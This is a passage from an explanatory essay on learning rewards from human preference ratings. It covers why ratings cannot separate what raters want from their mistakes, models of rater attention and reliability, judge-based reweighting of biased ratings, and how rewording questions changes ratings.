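- **The rater wants to make exactly the choices they made.** Each of those choices has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0. The planner is greedy, meaning that it takes whatever gives the most immediate reward.
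- **The rater wants to avoid exactly the choices they made.** Each of those choices has a reward of −1, and the planner always takes whatever gives the least immediate reward.

Training a chatbot on the first reward would not favour any answer over another. Training it on the second would teach it to copy the rater's mistakes, and training it on the third would teach it to avoid whatever the rater chose.

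A fourth pair is more troubling because it comes from a sensible explanation. Suppose the rater wants a safe dinner but judges safety by how well a recipe reads. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives a rater who wants an unsafe dinner and is systematically bad at getting one. The two reversals cancel, so both raters behave the same way.

The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry. The probability of choosing A is σ(βΔ), which stays the same if both β and Δ change sign. For the same ratings, changing the size of β only changes the units of Δ, but changing its sign reverses every ranking. Developers avoid this by assuming that β is positive, so that raters tend to choose what is better, which is reasonable but doesn't come from the ratings.

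### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann examine whether a learner that prefers simple explanations would reject the absurd pairs, which seem contrived. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, and argue in three steps.

1. Adding a short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns any pair that fits the behaviour into a program for the behaviour. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
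2. A few extra instructions turn a program for the behaviour into any of the three absurd pairs. Those pairs are therefore close to the shortest possible.
3. Reversing a planner and its reward takes only two minus signs, so a sensible pair and its reversal are about the same length.

This shows that a sensible pair can't be much simpler than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that the sensible pair is more complex, because it has to specify the size of each bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain, for example, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible pair therefore contains information that isn't in the behaviour,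 about the judgement of whoever drew it up.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last claim as a conjecture, and they describe their main results about simplicity as semi-formal. The results are semi-formal partly because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

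Small differences in length can also matter. A learner that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit would favour one that is ten bits shorter by about 1,000 to one. Such a learner might reject the reversed pair because of its two minus signs, but which pair needs them depends on the language. In a language built around minimising rather than maximising, the sensible pair might need them instead.

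Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time still leaves the absurd pairs among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that mixtures of those pairs would still pass.

### Assumptions that ratings cannot supply

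Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which it can't derive from observation alone. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't infer what ought to be from what is. Normative assumptions concern which rewards are likely, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Two examples are "people rarely want food poisoning" and "raters choose the better answer more often than not".

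People make such assumptions about each other all the time. If a friend misses a train after running for it, we assume they wanted to catch it. Our judgements about other people's mistakes often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that we share many of the same assumptions. They hope a few simple assumptions would be enough for a learner to work out the rest from data. Their argument depends on there being a right way to separate wants from errors, which Infante and colleagues would dispute.

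In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much a learner can work out with only a few assumptions. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around small grids, where some squares gave rewards or penalties. Some people were short-sighted, some misjudged the risk of slipping off course, and some gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones. The planner was a neural network, so it could learn biases that nobody had described in advance.

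The researchers assumed throughout that a person plans the same way on similar tasks. This assumption does not exclude the reversed pair, so they also tried adding two others.

- **The learner knows some of the rewards.** The network learned people's biases from 7,000 tasks where it was given the rewards, then used them to infer the rewards on another 1,000.
- **People are close to optimal.** The network first learned to imitate perfect planners. It then adjusted to fit people's actual behaviour while inferring their rewards.

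The table shows how much reward a system earned by acting on the inferred rewards, as a share of the most it could have earned. The figures are averages over the 12 kinds of people.

| What the learner assumed | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| People are optimal | 67.0% |
| People are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Biases are stable, and some rewards are known | 89.5% |
| Biases are stable, and people start close to optimal | 86.4% |
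| Biases are stable, with no further assumption | 2.6% |

The last result is about as bad as pursuing a random goal. In an interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah explained that the rewards in these grids were roughly symmetric, so a system that optimised a random reward would earn about zero on average.

Yet the learner with no further assumption, which had learned almost nothing about what people wanted, predicted their behaviour better. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted an optimal person's moves 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the learner that started from perfect planners. A developer choosing by prediction accuracy would therefore have picked the learner with no further assumption.

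Learning the biases also had a drawback, because the neural network planned imprecisely. When people chose optimally, an exact planning algorithm earned 98% of the possible reward, but the network that learned from known rewards earned only 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their results support this when people's choices had no random noise. With noise, the exact algorithm often did much worse, earning only 9% with Boltzmann-rational people.

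These were simulated people on simple tasks, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases on different tasks. For ratings, assuming stable biases would mean that a rater swayed by fluency on recipes is swayed just as much on medical advice, which may be false, especially if the rater is a nurse.

### Close calls and hidden differences

Raters don't examine every pair of answers equally closely. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proposes a rater model in which the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B are

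ℓ = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the reward gap that the rater would see after considering everything relevant. *Attention* (β) is how strongly that gap affects the choice, and it can't be negative. The *default* (η) is any pull towards A that doesn't depend on the gap, such as one caused by A's position on the screen or its familiar format. Both β and η can vary between pairs, whereas the models in earlier sections mostly used a single β.

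The formula is based on the economic theory of *rational inattention*, in which people weigh the benefit of knowing more against the effort of finding out. They pay less attention when the relevant facts are harder to check. Xing uses the theory to motivate the formula rather than to prove it in general.

Suppose 55% of raters choose A, so that ℓ is 0.2. Each row of the table explains this result exactly.

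| Explanation | Default (η) | Attention (β) | Reward gap (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are almost equally good | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A is much better, but few raters notice | 0 | 0.05 | 4 |
| A is worse, but its format appeals to raters | 2.2 | 1 | −2 |

The plain Bradley–Terry model, with β fixed at 1, gives a gap of 0.2 in every case. That gap is harmless if the two answers really are close. But if one answer contains a dangerous mistake that most raters miss, the reward model will give the mistake little weight. Xing therefore suggests being especially suspicious of near-even splits on questions about safety.

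Low attention also makes ratings less informative, even when we know how low it is. Suppose there is no default, and we want to know whether A is better than B by 1 or worse by 1, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. Xing's lower bound implies that we need at least 4 independent votes when β is 1 and at least 325 when β is 0.1; when β is 0, no number of votes is enough. When attention is low, dividing it by ten multiplies the number of votes we need by about a hundred.

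### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can also put answers in the wrong order. Suppose three bean recipes, A, B and C, have latent rewards of 2, 1 and 0. B and C are nearly identical, but C leaves out a step, so raters easily see that B is better. A is laid out so differently that comparing it with either of the others takes effort.

Xing's example has no defaults and uses these log-odds, where ε is a small positive number:

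| Pair | Reward gap (Δ) | Attention (β) | Log-odds for the better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε |

All the log-odds are positive, so the majority is right about every pair. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C should add up to the log-odds of A over C. Here they add up to 6ε, but the log-odds of A over C are only ε. No set of scores can match all three, so the fitted scores can only approximate them.

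We can set C's score to 0 and call the other two scores x for A and y for B. When the log-odds are small and raters compare every pair equally often, the best fit approximately minimises the total squared error:

(ε − (x − y))² + (ε − x)² + (5ε − y)²

Setting the derivatives with respect to x and y to zero gives two equations:

2x − y = 2ε  
2y − x = 4ε

The solution is x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3. The Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks B above A, although A is the best recipe and most raters prefer it to B.

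If ε is 0.4, raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 times, B wins 128 times and C wins 52 times. B has the most total wins because raters can easily see its advantage over C.

The earlier example with majorities of 51%, 51% and 99% had the same pattern, and Xing's model shows one way such votes could arise. The ranking also depends on which pairs a developer asks about. When the log-odds are small, A would come first if raters compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared each of the other pairs.

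A developer could detect this problem by checking whether the log-odds add up, but the check misses some of the most important errors. If raters give every long answer a bonus of 1, the bonus works exactly like extra reward, so the log-odds still add up and the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly with the wrong scores. Xing makes the same point about a systematic preference for concise answers or familiar formats.

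### Which explanations can ratings rule out?

When the log-odds don't add up, the ratings still don't show why. Xing proves that any set of rewards, with any levels of attention, can explain the ratings if we choose the right defaults. For each pair, the default only has to be

η = ℓ − βΔ

Suppose someone claims that C is the best of the three recipes, with rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, and that β is 1 for every pair. The reward gap between A and B is −1, so a default of ε + 1 in favour of A explains the votes between them. Defaults of ε + 2 for A over C and 5ε + 1 for B over C explain the other votes. This is much like Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, with attention and defaults in place of the planner. Requiring attention to be positive excludes the reversed planner but doesn't help if the defaults can take any value.

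The ratings are much more useful if we know there are no defaults. A majority for A over B then means that A is better, because attention can't be negative. In the three-recipe example, the majorities give the right order even though the Bradley–Terry scores do not. The ratings still don't show how large the gaps between rewards are, because rewards of 100, 1 and 0 would fit as well as 2, 1 and 0, with different levels of attention.

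The assumption that there are no defaults is therefore a powerful normative one. It is also false in the bean stew example, where fluency leads most raters to choose the dangerous recipe.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls the set of rewards that remain possible the *feasible set* and proposes choosing whatever performs best under the least favourable reward in that set. This could be useful when reasonable assumptions leave only a few possible rewards. If every reward is still possible, the result by Everitt and colleagues shows that even the most cautious choice has a very bad worst case.

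### Evidence from votes on chatbots

Xing looked for log-odds that don't add up in data from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The dataset had 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the comparisons, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group contained 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

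The test measures the *cyclic share*, the part of the squared log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. It is about 31% in the three-recipe example and was 4.2% in the Arena data.

Chance produces some cyclic share, because percentages from a limited number of votes are not exact. Xing therefore fitted a Bradley–Terry model and used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times. The simulations had an average cyclic share of 2.5%, and few reached the observed 4.2% (p = 0.008). This is fairly strong evidence that no single set of scores fully explains how people voted, although the scores missed only a small part of the pattern.

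The result depends partly on how the analysis treats ties. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for each model, the evidence weakened (p = 0.06). It was no longer statistically significant when the analysis also included pairs with few votes. Xing suggests that ties add many uninformative votes, which dilute the pattern. That may be right, but a rater can also be correct in judging two answers equally good.

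The Arena votes are consistent with Xing's explanation, but they don't show that uneven attention was the cause. The platform chose which pairs of models people compared, and Xing notes that the data pool votes from different people on different prompts. Pooling can produce log-odds that don't add up even if every voter was careful, as with the cooks who had tinned or dried beans.

### What response times add

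Xing needed a task where the true gap was known to test whether anything besides the choice itself reveals the gap's size. In an existing dataset, 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, trying to pick the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew which bar was better and by how much.

Xing's β, which measures how strongly the true gap affected a person's choices, was about six times as large for the most sensitive person as for the least sensitive. β combines attention with effort and eyesight, so this doesn't show how much of the difference came from attention.

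People also took longer when the choice was harder. They averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Xing measured how informative this was in *bits*, where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. A single choice gave 0.33 bits about which bar was better, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. The response time gave 0.035 bits about the size, which is still very little, so a developer would need many response times to estimate a gap well.

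For the same true gap, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was also associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as making the bar one step better. But people may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it, so looking may not have caused the choice.

Some researchers already use response times to learn rewards. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that they cost almost nothing to collect and don't interrupt the user. Earlier work it describes combined response times with choices using a *diffusion model*, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until they have enough to decide. Learning from both took substantially less data than learning from choices alone. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that response times often correlate with the reward gaps models learn from choices, but acknowledges that the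 relationship is complicated.

These findings show that response times can help predict how strongly people favour an option, but not necessarily how good the option is for them. A reward gap learned from choices includes any pull from fluency or length, so a response time can match the gap and still be misleading. The bean stew rater, who has never heard of the toxin, may quickly and confidently choose the dangerous recipe. A learner that treated speed as a sign of a large reward gap would then become more confident that the dangerous recipe is better.

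Response times may still help with near-even splits. If raters spent only a few seconds on two long answers, they probably didn't read them closely, and the split is weak evidence of which is better. If they took several minutes, the answers are more likely to be close in quality, but the raters might have searched for a mistake and failed to find it. Xing's evidence comes from a task of judging angles, where everything relevant was on the screen, and Xing cautions that it doesn't show how people behave when they rate chatbot answers.

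### Information that could break the tie

One way to separate reward from error is to use cases where we already know the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how economists did this with professional tennis players. They assumed a server's reward was 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some further assumptions, they could then infer what the players believed about how different serves affected their chances. Normally we would have to guess both what the players wanted and what they believed.

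In his interview with Shah, Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning that one does, so in standard decision theory they are twice as valuable. A second $1,000, by contrast, may matter less to someone than the first.

A developer could do something similar with ratings. Suppose food scientists find pairs of recipes that are equally good overall but differ in fluency. Since Δ is 0, the log-odds of choosing the more fluent recipe equal the default, η. If raters choose it 88% of the time, η is 2. In the earlier example, 80% of raters chose the dangerous bean recipe, which gives log-odds of 1.39. Subtracting 2 leaves −0.61, so the safe recipe is better. But this works only if fluency has the same effect on both kinds of comparison, which is the assumption of stable biases that Shah and colleagues made.

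Developers could also change how much raters know. Suppose they give some raters a food safety guide, and the share choosing the dangerous recipe falls from 80% to 60%. Most raters still choose it. But if the guide increased attention from β₁ to β₂ and left the default unchanged, the default cancels when we subtract the old log-odds from the new ones:

ℓ₂ − ℓ₁ = (β₂ − β₁)Δ

The log-odds fell from 1.39 to 0.41, so the left side is −0.98. Since β₂ is larger than β₁, Δ must be negative, and the safe recipe is better. We can work this out without knowing the default or either level of attention, but we do need to know that the guide made raters more sensitive to the real difference and didn't simply push them towards one answer. Telling raters to distrust friendly recipes could produce the same fall.

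More time alone would not have the same effect, because the recipe doesn't mention the toxin. A rater could study it for an hour and be no more likely to notice the danger.

Another source of information is how people reach their decisions. *Learning human preferences* distinguishes *black-box* knowledge of what someone would do in any situation from *white-box* knowledge of the process inside. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which opposite goals lead to the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he will win.

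If we could see that Alice had calculated the odds from her cards and ignored Bob's behaviour, we would conclude that she wanted the money. Asking raters to explain their choices might provide similar information. A rater who says "I picked A because it was easier to read" hasn't claimed that A is safe. But people don't always know why they chose something. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that even a complete view of someone's thinking would need interpretation. In Alice's case, we would have to know which part of her brain represented her estimate of winning.

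All of these methods rely on judgements that don't come from the ratings. The food scientists have to decide which recipes are equally good, and whoever writes the safety guide has to decide what raters should know. Almost everyone would accept those judgements when they concern a toxin. It would be much harder to write a guide to choosing a letter of condolence without also telling raters which letter to prefer.

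## How can a learner discount or repair unreliable ratings?

Ratings alone can't show where raters err, so any correction has to add information from elsewhere, and it can fix only the errors that this information covers. A developer might assume that raters are right more often than wrong, and give less weight to those who disagree with the rest. The developer might also ask a judge, such as another AI model, which ratings look mistaken, or change the question raters answer, which requires deciding what they should judge.

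### Weighting raters by how much they agree

Companies often test raters on questions with known answers, but such questions cost money and don't exist for every task. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, try to manage without them by estimating the rewards and each worker's reliability from the same votes. Worker s has their own rationality parameter, β_s, between −1 and 1:

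P(worker s chooses A over B) = σ(β_s Δ)

A worker with a negative β tends to choose the worse answer, perhaps out of malice or because they misread the instructions.

The method starts by giving every worker a β of 0.8 and finding the rewards that best explain their choices. It then updates each worker's β:

β_s = Σd / (2Σκd²)

Here d is the estimated reward of the answer the worker chose minus that of the answer they rejected, κ is a positive number calculated from the current estimates, and the sums run over all of the worker's comparisons. So β is positive if the worker's choices mostly agree with the estimated rewards, and negative if they mostly disagree. The method then re-estimates the rewards using the new βs, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The full formula also has a term that pulls β towards zero for workers who have made few comparisons.

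As with a single β, reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves the probability of every vote unchanged, so this method can't determine from the votes which end of the ranking is the top. Suppose seven workers usually agree with one another and three usually choose the opposite. The votes fit equally well whether the seven are reliable and the three are adversaries, or the reverse. The method can't assume that every β is positive, because it needs negative βs to identify adversaries. Shejole and colleagues fix the zero point and units of the rewards by making them average zero with a typical size of 1, but reversing all the rewards changes neither of these.

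The starting value of 0.8 decides the sign of the result. If every worker started at −0.8, the same steps would reverse the ranking. Shejole and colleagues report identical performance from positive and negative starts. That is possible only if something besides the votes corrected the ranking's direction before it was scored, or if the score ignored direction.

Starting at 0.8 amounts to assuming that the workers, taken together, are right more often than wrong. This is reasonable for most tasks, but it fails when most workers make the same mistake. Suppose fluency has led the majority to choose dangerous recipes, so the estimated rewards put each dangerous recipe ahead of a safe one by 1. A food scientist makes ten of these comparisons and chooses the safe recipe seven times. With those rewards, her β settles at −0.85. This is worse than ignoring her, because a negative β makes the method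 count each of her votes for a safe recipe as evidence for the dangerous one.

### How well reliability estimates work

Shejole and colleagues tested their method on 250,249 comparisons in which workers chose the older of two faces. Its ranking put 79.2% of pairs in the right order by the people's real ages, compared with 79.0% for the plain Bradley–Terry model. On a smaller dataset about which of two passages was harder to read, their method scored 69.6% and Bradley–Terry 68.0%. An older method that also estimates reliability did slightly better, at 70.0%.

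These gains are small, perhaps partly because the people who collected the face comparisons had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. The method helped much more when the researchers added simulated spammers to the data. Some spammers chose at random, some always picked the same side of the screen, and some deliberately chose the worse option. As their share rose to 44%, the plain model's rankings became much less accurate, while methods that estimated reliability held up well. But the spammers never became a majority, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when most workers are wrong.

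Estimating a β for every worker also requires enough data. In simulations without adversaries, simpler methods did better when there were few comparisons, because they had fewer numbers to estimate.

FactorBT, another method in the tests, uses an additional kind of outside information. The developer lists features that should not affect a choice, such as an answer's position on the screen, and the method estimates how strongly each worker responds to them. Listing screen position is easy to justify, but listing fluency is harder because fluency has some legitimate effect on ratings.

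### Asking the same thing twice

A developer can also check whether raters are consistent by comparing each rater's answers to two questions that should get the same answer. The developer needs outside information that the answers should match, but doesn't need to know the correct answer.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such repeats in existing data in *Position*. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful requests were, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. For pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of paired ratings by the same person differed by more than 30 points.

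These inconsistencies did not cancel out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent judgements tend to be permissive. However, someone who rates everything at 100 is perfectly consistent, so part of the difference could come from people who used only the top of the scale. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

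Consistency checks are useful for finding people who had no real opinion or weren't paying attention. They don't catch the bean stew rater, who would choose the dangerous recipe every time, or people who consistently misunderstand the question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator might take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

### Weighting individual ratings

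A rater can be reliable on some questions and not on others, so Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each rating its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability, D, that a rating reflects a cognitive bias. The rating's β is then

β = σ(k(θ − D))

The threshold (θ) is the value of D at which β falls to 0.5, and k sets how sharply β falls. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a rating with a 30% chance of bias got a β of 0.95, and one with a 50% chance got 0.05. In practice, this is close to keeping some ratings and dropping others.

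One of the biases they consider appears in a puzzle by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read about Linda, who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The judge looks at which answer the rater chose, so a rater who avoids the mistake keeps a high β.

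Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions that test for such biases. CogBias, the larger set, covers 29 biases in their version, and BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases. They turned each question into a choice between a sound answer and a biased one, then constructed the ratings themselves, usually with three favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the sound answer. They trained a reward model on these ratings, used it to train a language model, and tested how often that model gave the sound answer.

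On CogBias, the language model gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time. Before any of this training, it did so 42.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two options. When every rating had the same β, the figure was about 2%, whether that β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. This fits the earlier point that a single β only changes the units of the rewards.

The results depended on how many of the ratings were biased:

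| Biased ratings for each sound one | Sound answers with a fixed β | Sound answers with a β for each rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method also worked with a different language model, raising its score from 45.8% to 60.0%. On BRU, it reached 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for a fixed β. That was 8.3 percentage points better than the untrained model, but the difference was not statistically significant on a test of only 21 questions.

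### A lower β is not the same as a smaller weight

There are two ways to make a rating count for less. One is to multiply its loss by a weight, w. The other is to put β inside the logistic function:

weighted loss = −w log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

loss with β = −log σ(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

Horter and colleagues describe β as a weight, but the formula in their training settings puts it inside the logistic function. With a β of 0.1, a rating still counts in full but is modelled as coming from someone who barely responds to the difference between the answers, whereas a weight of 0.1 would make it count as a tenth of a rating.

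Suppose 75% of raters choose A over B and every rating gets the value 0.1. If that value is a weight, all the losses shrink equally, so the best-fitting reward gap Δ is still 1.1. If it is β, the product βΔ has to equal 1.1, so the gap becomes 11. A low β means that raters barely notice differences, so a three-to-one preference for A implies that A is far better. A developer who used β only to discount these ratings would therefore exaggerate what they show.

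The two methods agree more closely when only some of the ratings are suspect. Suppose three biased ratings, each with a value of 0.1, favour one answer, and one sound rating with a value of 1 favours the other. The best-fitting gap in favour of the second answer is 1.2 with weights and 1.6 with β. For a pair of answers considered on its own, both methods favour the answer with the higher total value, which here is the second, by 1 to 0.3.

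The choice probably made little difference in the CogBias experiment, because the formula puts most βs near 0 or 1. Both methods ignore the rating when β is 0, and they are identical when β is 1. The choice would matter more for a judge whose estimates were often close to the threshold.

Neither method has a term for bias in a particular direction, like the fluency term b in the earlier formula σ(Δ + b). Lowering β can only discard biased ratings, so the learner still needs some sound ones. If every rater chose the dangerous bean recipe and the judge recognised the mistake, the learner would have almost no evidence about which recipe was better.

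### What the judge needed to know

The judge on CogBias was a small language model that recognised some biases much better than others. For the 21 biases where it picked out the biased answer more than 85% of the time, the trained model gave the sound answer at least 80 percentage points more often than with a fixed β. For the four where the judge was close to guessing, the improvement was at most one percentage point.

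Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its estimates for those. They chose k and θ by testing which values best separated sound ratings from biased ones. This is a modest amount of labelling for a large dataset, but somebody has to know which answers are sound.

The experiments show that a fallible judge can stop mostly wrong ratings from spoiling a reward model, provided that the judge can recognise the mistake and the mistake is clearly defined. They provide much less evidence about open-ended preferences. There is no set of correct answers for letters of condolence, so a developer couldn't tell whether the judge was favouring the wrong ones or where to set the threshold. Real raters also don't choose between a correct answer and one that shows a clear-cut bias. A rater might choose a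 letter because it is warm, because it is long, and because it is the kind of letter they would want to receive, and only some of those reasons are mistakes.

### Changing the question

A developer can try to collect better ratings instead of correcting them afterwards. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different faults need different remedies, rather than one detailed noise model for every kind of unreliable rating. The developer should drop a rating if the person had no opinion, but rewrite the question if people read "helpful" in different ways.

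*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests whether people can learn to give ratings the way a learner assumes they do. Participants watched pairs of clips in which a vehicle moved around a grid, losing a point for each move and gaining 50 for reaching its goal. They might compare the clips by partial return (the points earned) or by regret (the shortfall from the best possible driving). The researchers taught everyone the scoring rules, so they knew which clip each standard favoured.

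Showing participants each clip's partial return or regret moved their choices towards the measure they were shown. This isn't practical for real ratings, because calculating either measure requires the reward that the developer is trying to learn. Training people to work out the measure themselves also clearly affected their choices, although each group had only ten people. In a later game with different rules, training in partial return still affected choices, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out, and those participants reported more trouble focusing.

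The cheapest change was to reword the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and other groups of nine or ten people saw one of these:

| Question | What it was meant to encourage | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Judging by partial return | Small but statistically significant |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Judging by regret | Small and not significant |
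| "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Judging by points earned and where the vehicle ends up | Not significant, but a significant shift towards regret |

The last question came from a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, so a good decision could turn out badly. The question's wording affected a standard the researchers weren't targeting more than the one they were, which suggests that developers should test a new question before relying on it.

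Asking more than one question could also provide information that no single question does. The researchers give the example of a lottery, where judging outcomes shows that winning is better than losing, and judging decisions shows that buying a ticket was a mistake. A developer could similarly ask bean stew raters which recipe is easier to follow and, separately, which is safer to eat. This would stop clarity from counting as safety in an overall verdict, but it wouldn't tell raters about the toxin. Participants in the grid experiment all knew the scoring rules, so the results show that questions and training can change how people report what they know, but not that either can correct a false belief.

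Survey researchers have long studied how wording affects answers. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that human feedback is partly a survey, since developers choose whom to ask, tell them how to answer and combine the results. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards in several ways, including in *construct validity* (whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure) and in defining the population the raters are supposed to represent.

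People may answer even a well-worded question strategically. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites experiments in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes set aside their own judgement to teach it a norm they wanted it to follow. Their ratings were evidence of how they thought the system should behave, which may be what a developer wants to know, but not of what they would have preferred for themselves.

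### Does the judge's standard replace the rater's?

The main objection to using a judge is that the reward model learns the judge's opinions. Suppose 99 raters choose recipe A and one chooses recipe B. If the judge puts the chance of bias at 60% for each rater who chose A and 20% for the one who chose B, the formula with k = 30 and θ = 0.4 gives each A rater a β of about 0.0025 and the B rater a β of almost 1. The βs for A add up to only about 0.24, so the single rating for B outweighs all 99 for A.

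The judge doubts only the ratings that favour A, so in effect it rebuts them by giving a reason to prefer B, rather than undercutting them by merely questioning their reliability. An experiment on BRU supports this reading. When Horter and colleagues lowered β according to how likely the question was to provoke a bias, whichever answer the rater chose, the trained model gave the sound answer 9.4% of the time, no better than with a fixed β. When they based β only on the judge's view of the chosen answer, the figure was 54.6%.

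Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide what people really prefer risks being paternalistic. They reply that they reinterpret ratings only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that biases which help people decide quickly should be examined before they enter systems that many others will rely on.

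This reply works well for the Linda puzzle, because the judge is applying a rule of probability that most people would accept once they understood it. It is less convincing for some other biases on their list, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which is letting money already spent influence what to do next. Someone who finishes a dull evening course because they have paid for it may be making a mistake, or may care about finishing what they start. Experiments can show that people often behave this way without showing which explanation is true of a particular rater.

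The reply also doesn't make the judge reliable. Even after the researchers corrected its estimates, the CogBias judge misidentified the more biased answer in about 18% of pairs. Horter and colleagues note that language models tend to acquire human biases in training, so a judge may share the fault it is supposed to detect. They expect recognising a bias to be easier than avoiding it, which is plausible except for the four biases their judge could barely recognise.

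Rewriting the question doesn't avoid the objection either. D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that human feedback is also a form of content moderation, because instructions to raters help determine what a system may say. A developer who tells raters to prefer cautious answers has partly decided what the system may say before anyone rates anything. D'Alonzo and colleagues studied OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and concluded that developers disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate such choices properly.

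A developer could reduce the risk by recording every case where the judge overturns a clear majority and asking some of the raters about it. If the raters withdraw their choice after learning about the toxin, the judge has applied a standard they already held. If they understand the judge's reason and still prefer the warmer letter, the developer has much less reason to call their rating a mistake.

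## Should the first judgement count, or the considered one?

A developer who asks raters whether they would withdraw a choice after learning about the toxin is treating their second answer as better evidence than their first. Hardly anyone would object in that case. But people can reconsider a judgement in several ways, which don't always lead to the same answer.

### Four kinds of considered judgement

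Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for comments on her first chapter and gets two answers. Answer A praises the chapter, while answer B says it is too slow and recommends cutting a third of it. She gives A a thumbs-up, then reconsiders four times over the next month.

- With *more time*, she rereads both answers and notices that the praise in A could apply to any chapter. She now prefers B.
- With *more information*, she discovers that B's advice comes from a guide to writing thrillers, and she is writing a quiet family story. She prefers A.
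- With *experience of the consequences*, she changes her mind again. She made the cuts anyway, and friends who had given up on the old version finished the new one. She prefers B.
- Finally, she asks whether she *endorses her own preference*. She realises that she has begun to judge her writing by how quickly her friends get through it, and she wishes she hadn't. She wants to be a writer who would have kept the slow chapter, so she sides with A.

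She had a sensible reason each time, and her latest verdict is not necessarily the best one. A developer who surveyed her a week earlier would have recorded the opposite answer.

The four kinds of reconsidering also correct different mistakes. Information would correct the bean stew rater's mistake immediately, while more time wouldn't help. Experience would correct it too, but only after someone had been poisoned. Reflecting on their own preferences wouldn't help, because the rater already wants a safe dinner and is content with that preference.

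### What more time changes

Checking the facts in a lecture might take five hours, so nobody can collect millions of such careful judgements, but a website can collect millions of quick reactions for almost nothing. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tested whether an algorithm could use people's fast judgements to predict their slow ones. The work was a joint project of Oxford University and Ought, a research organisation.

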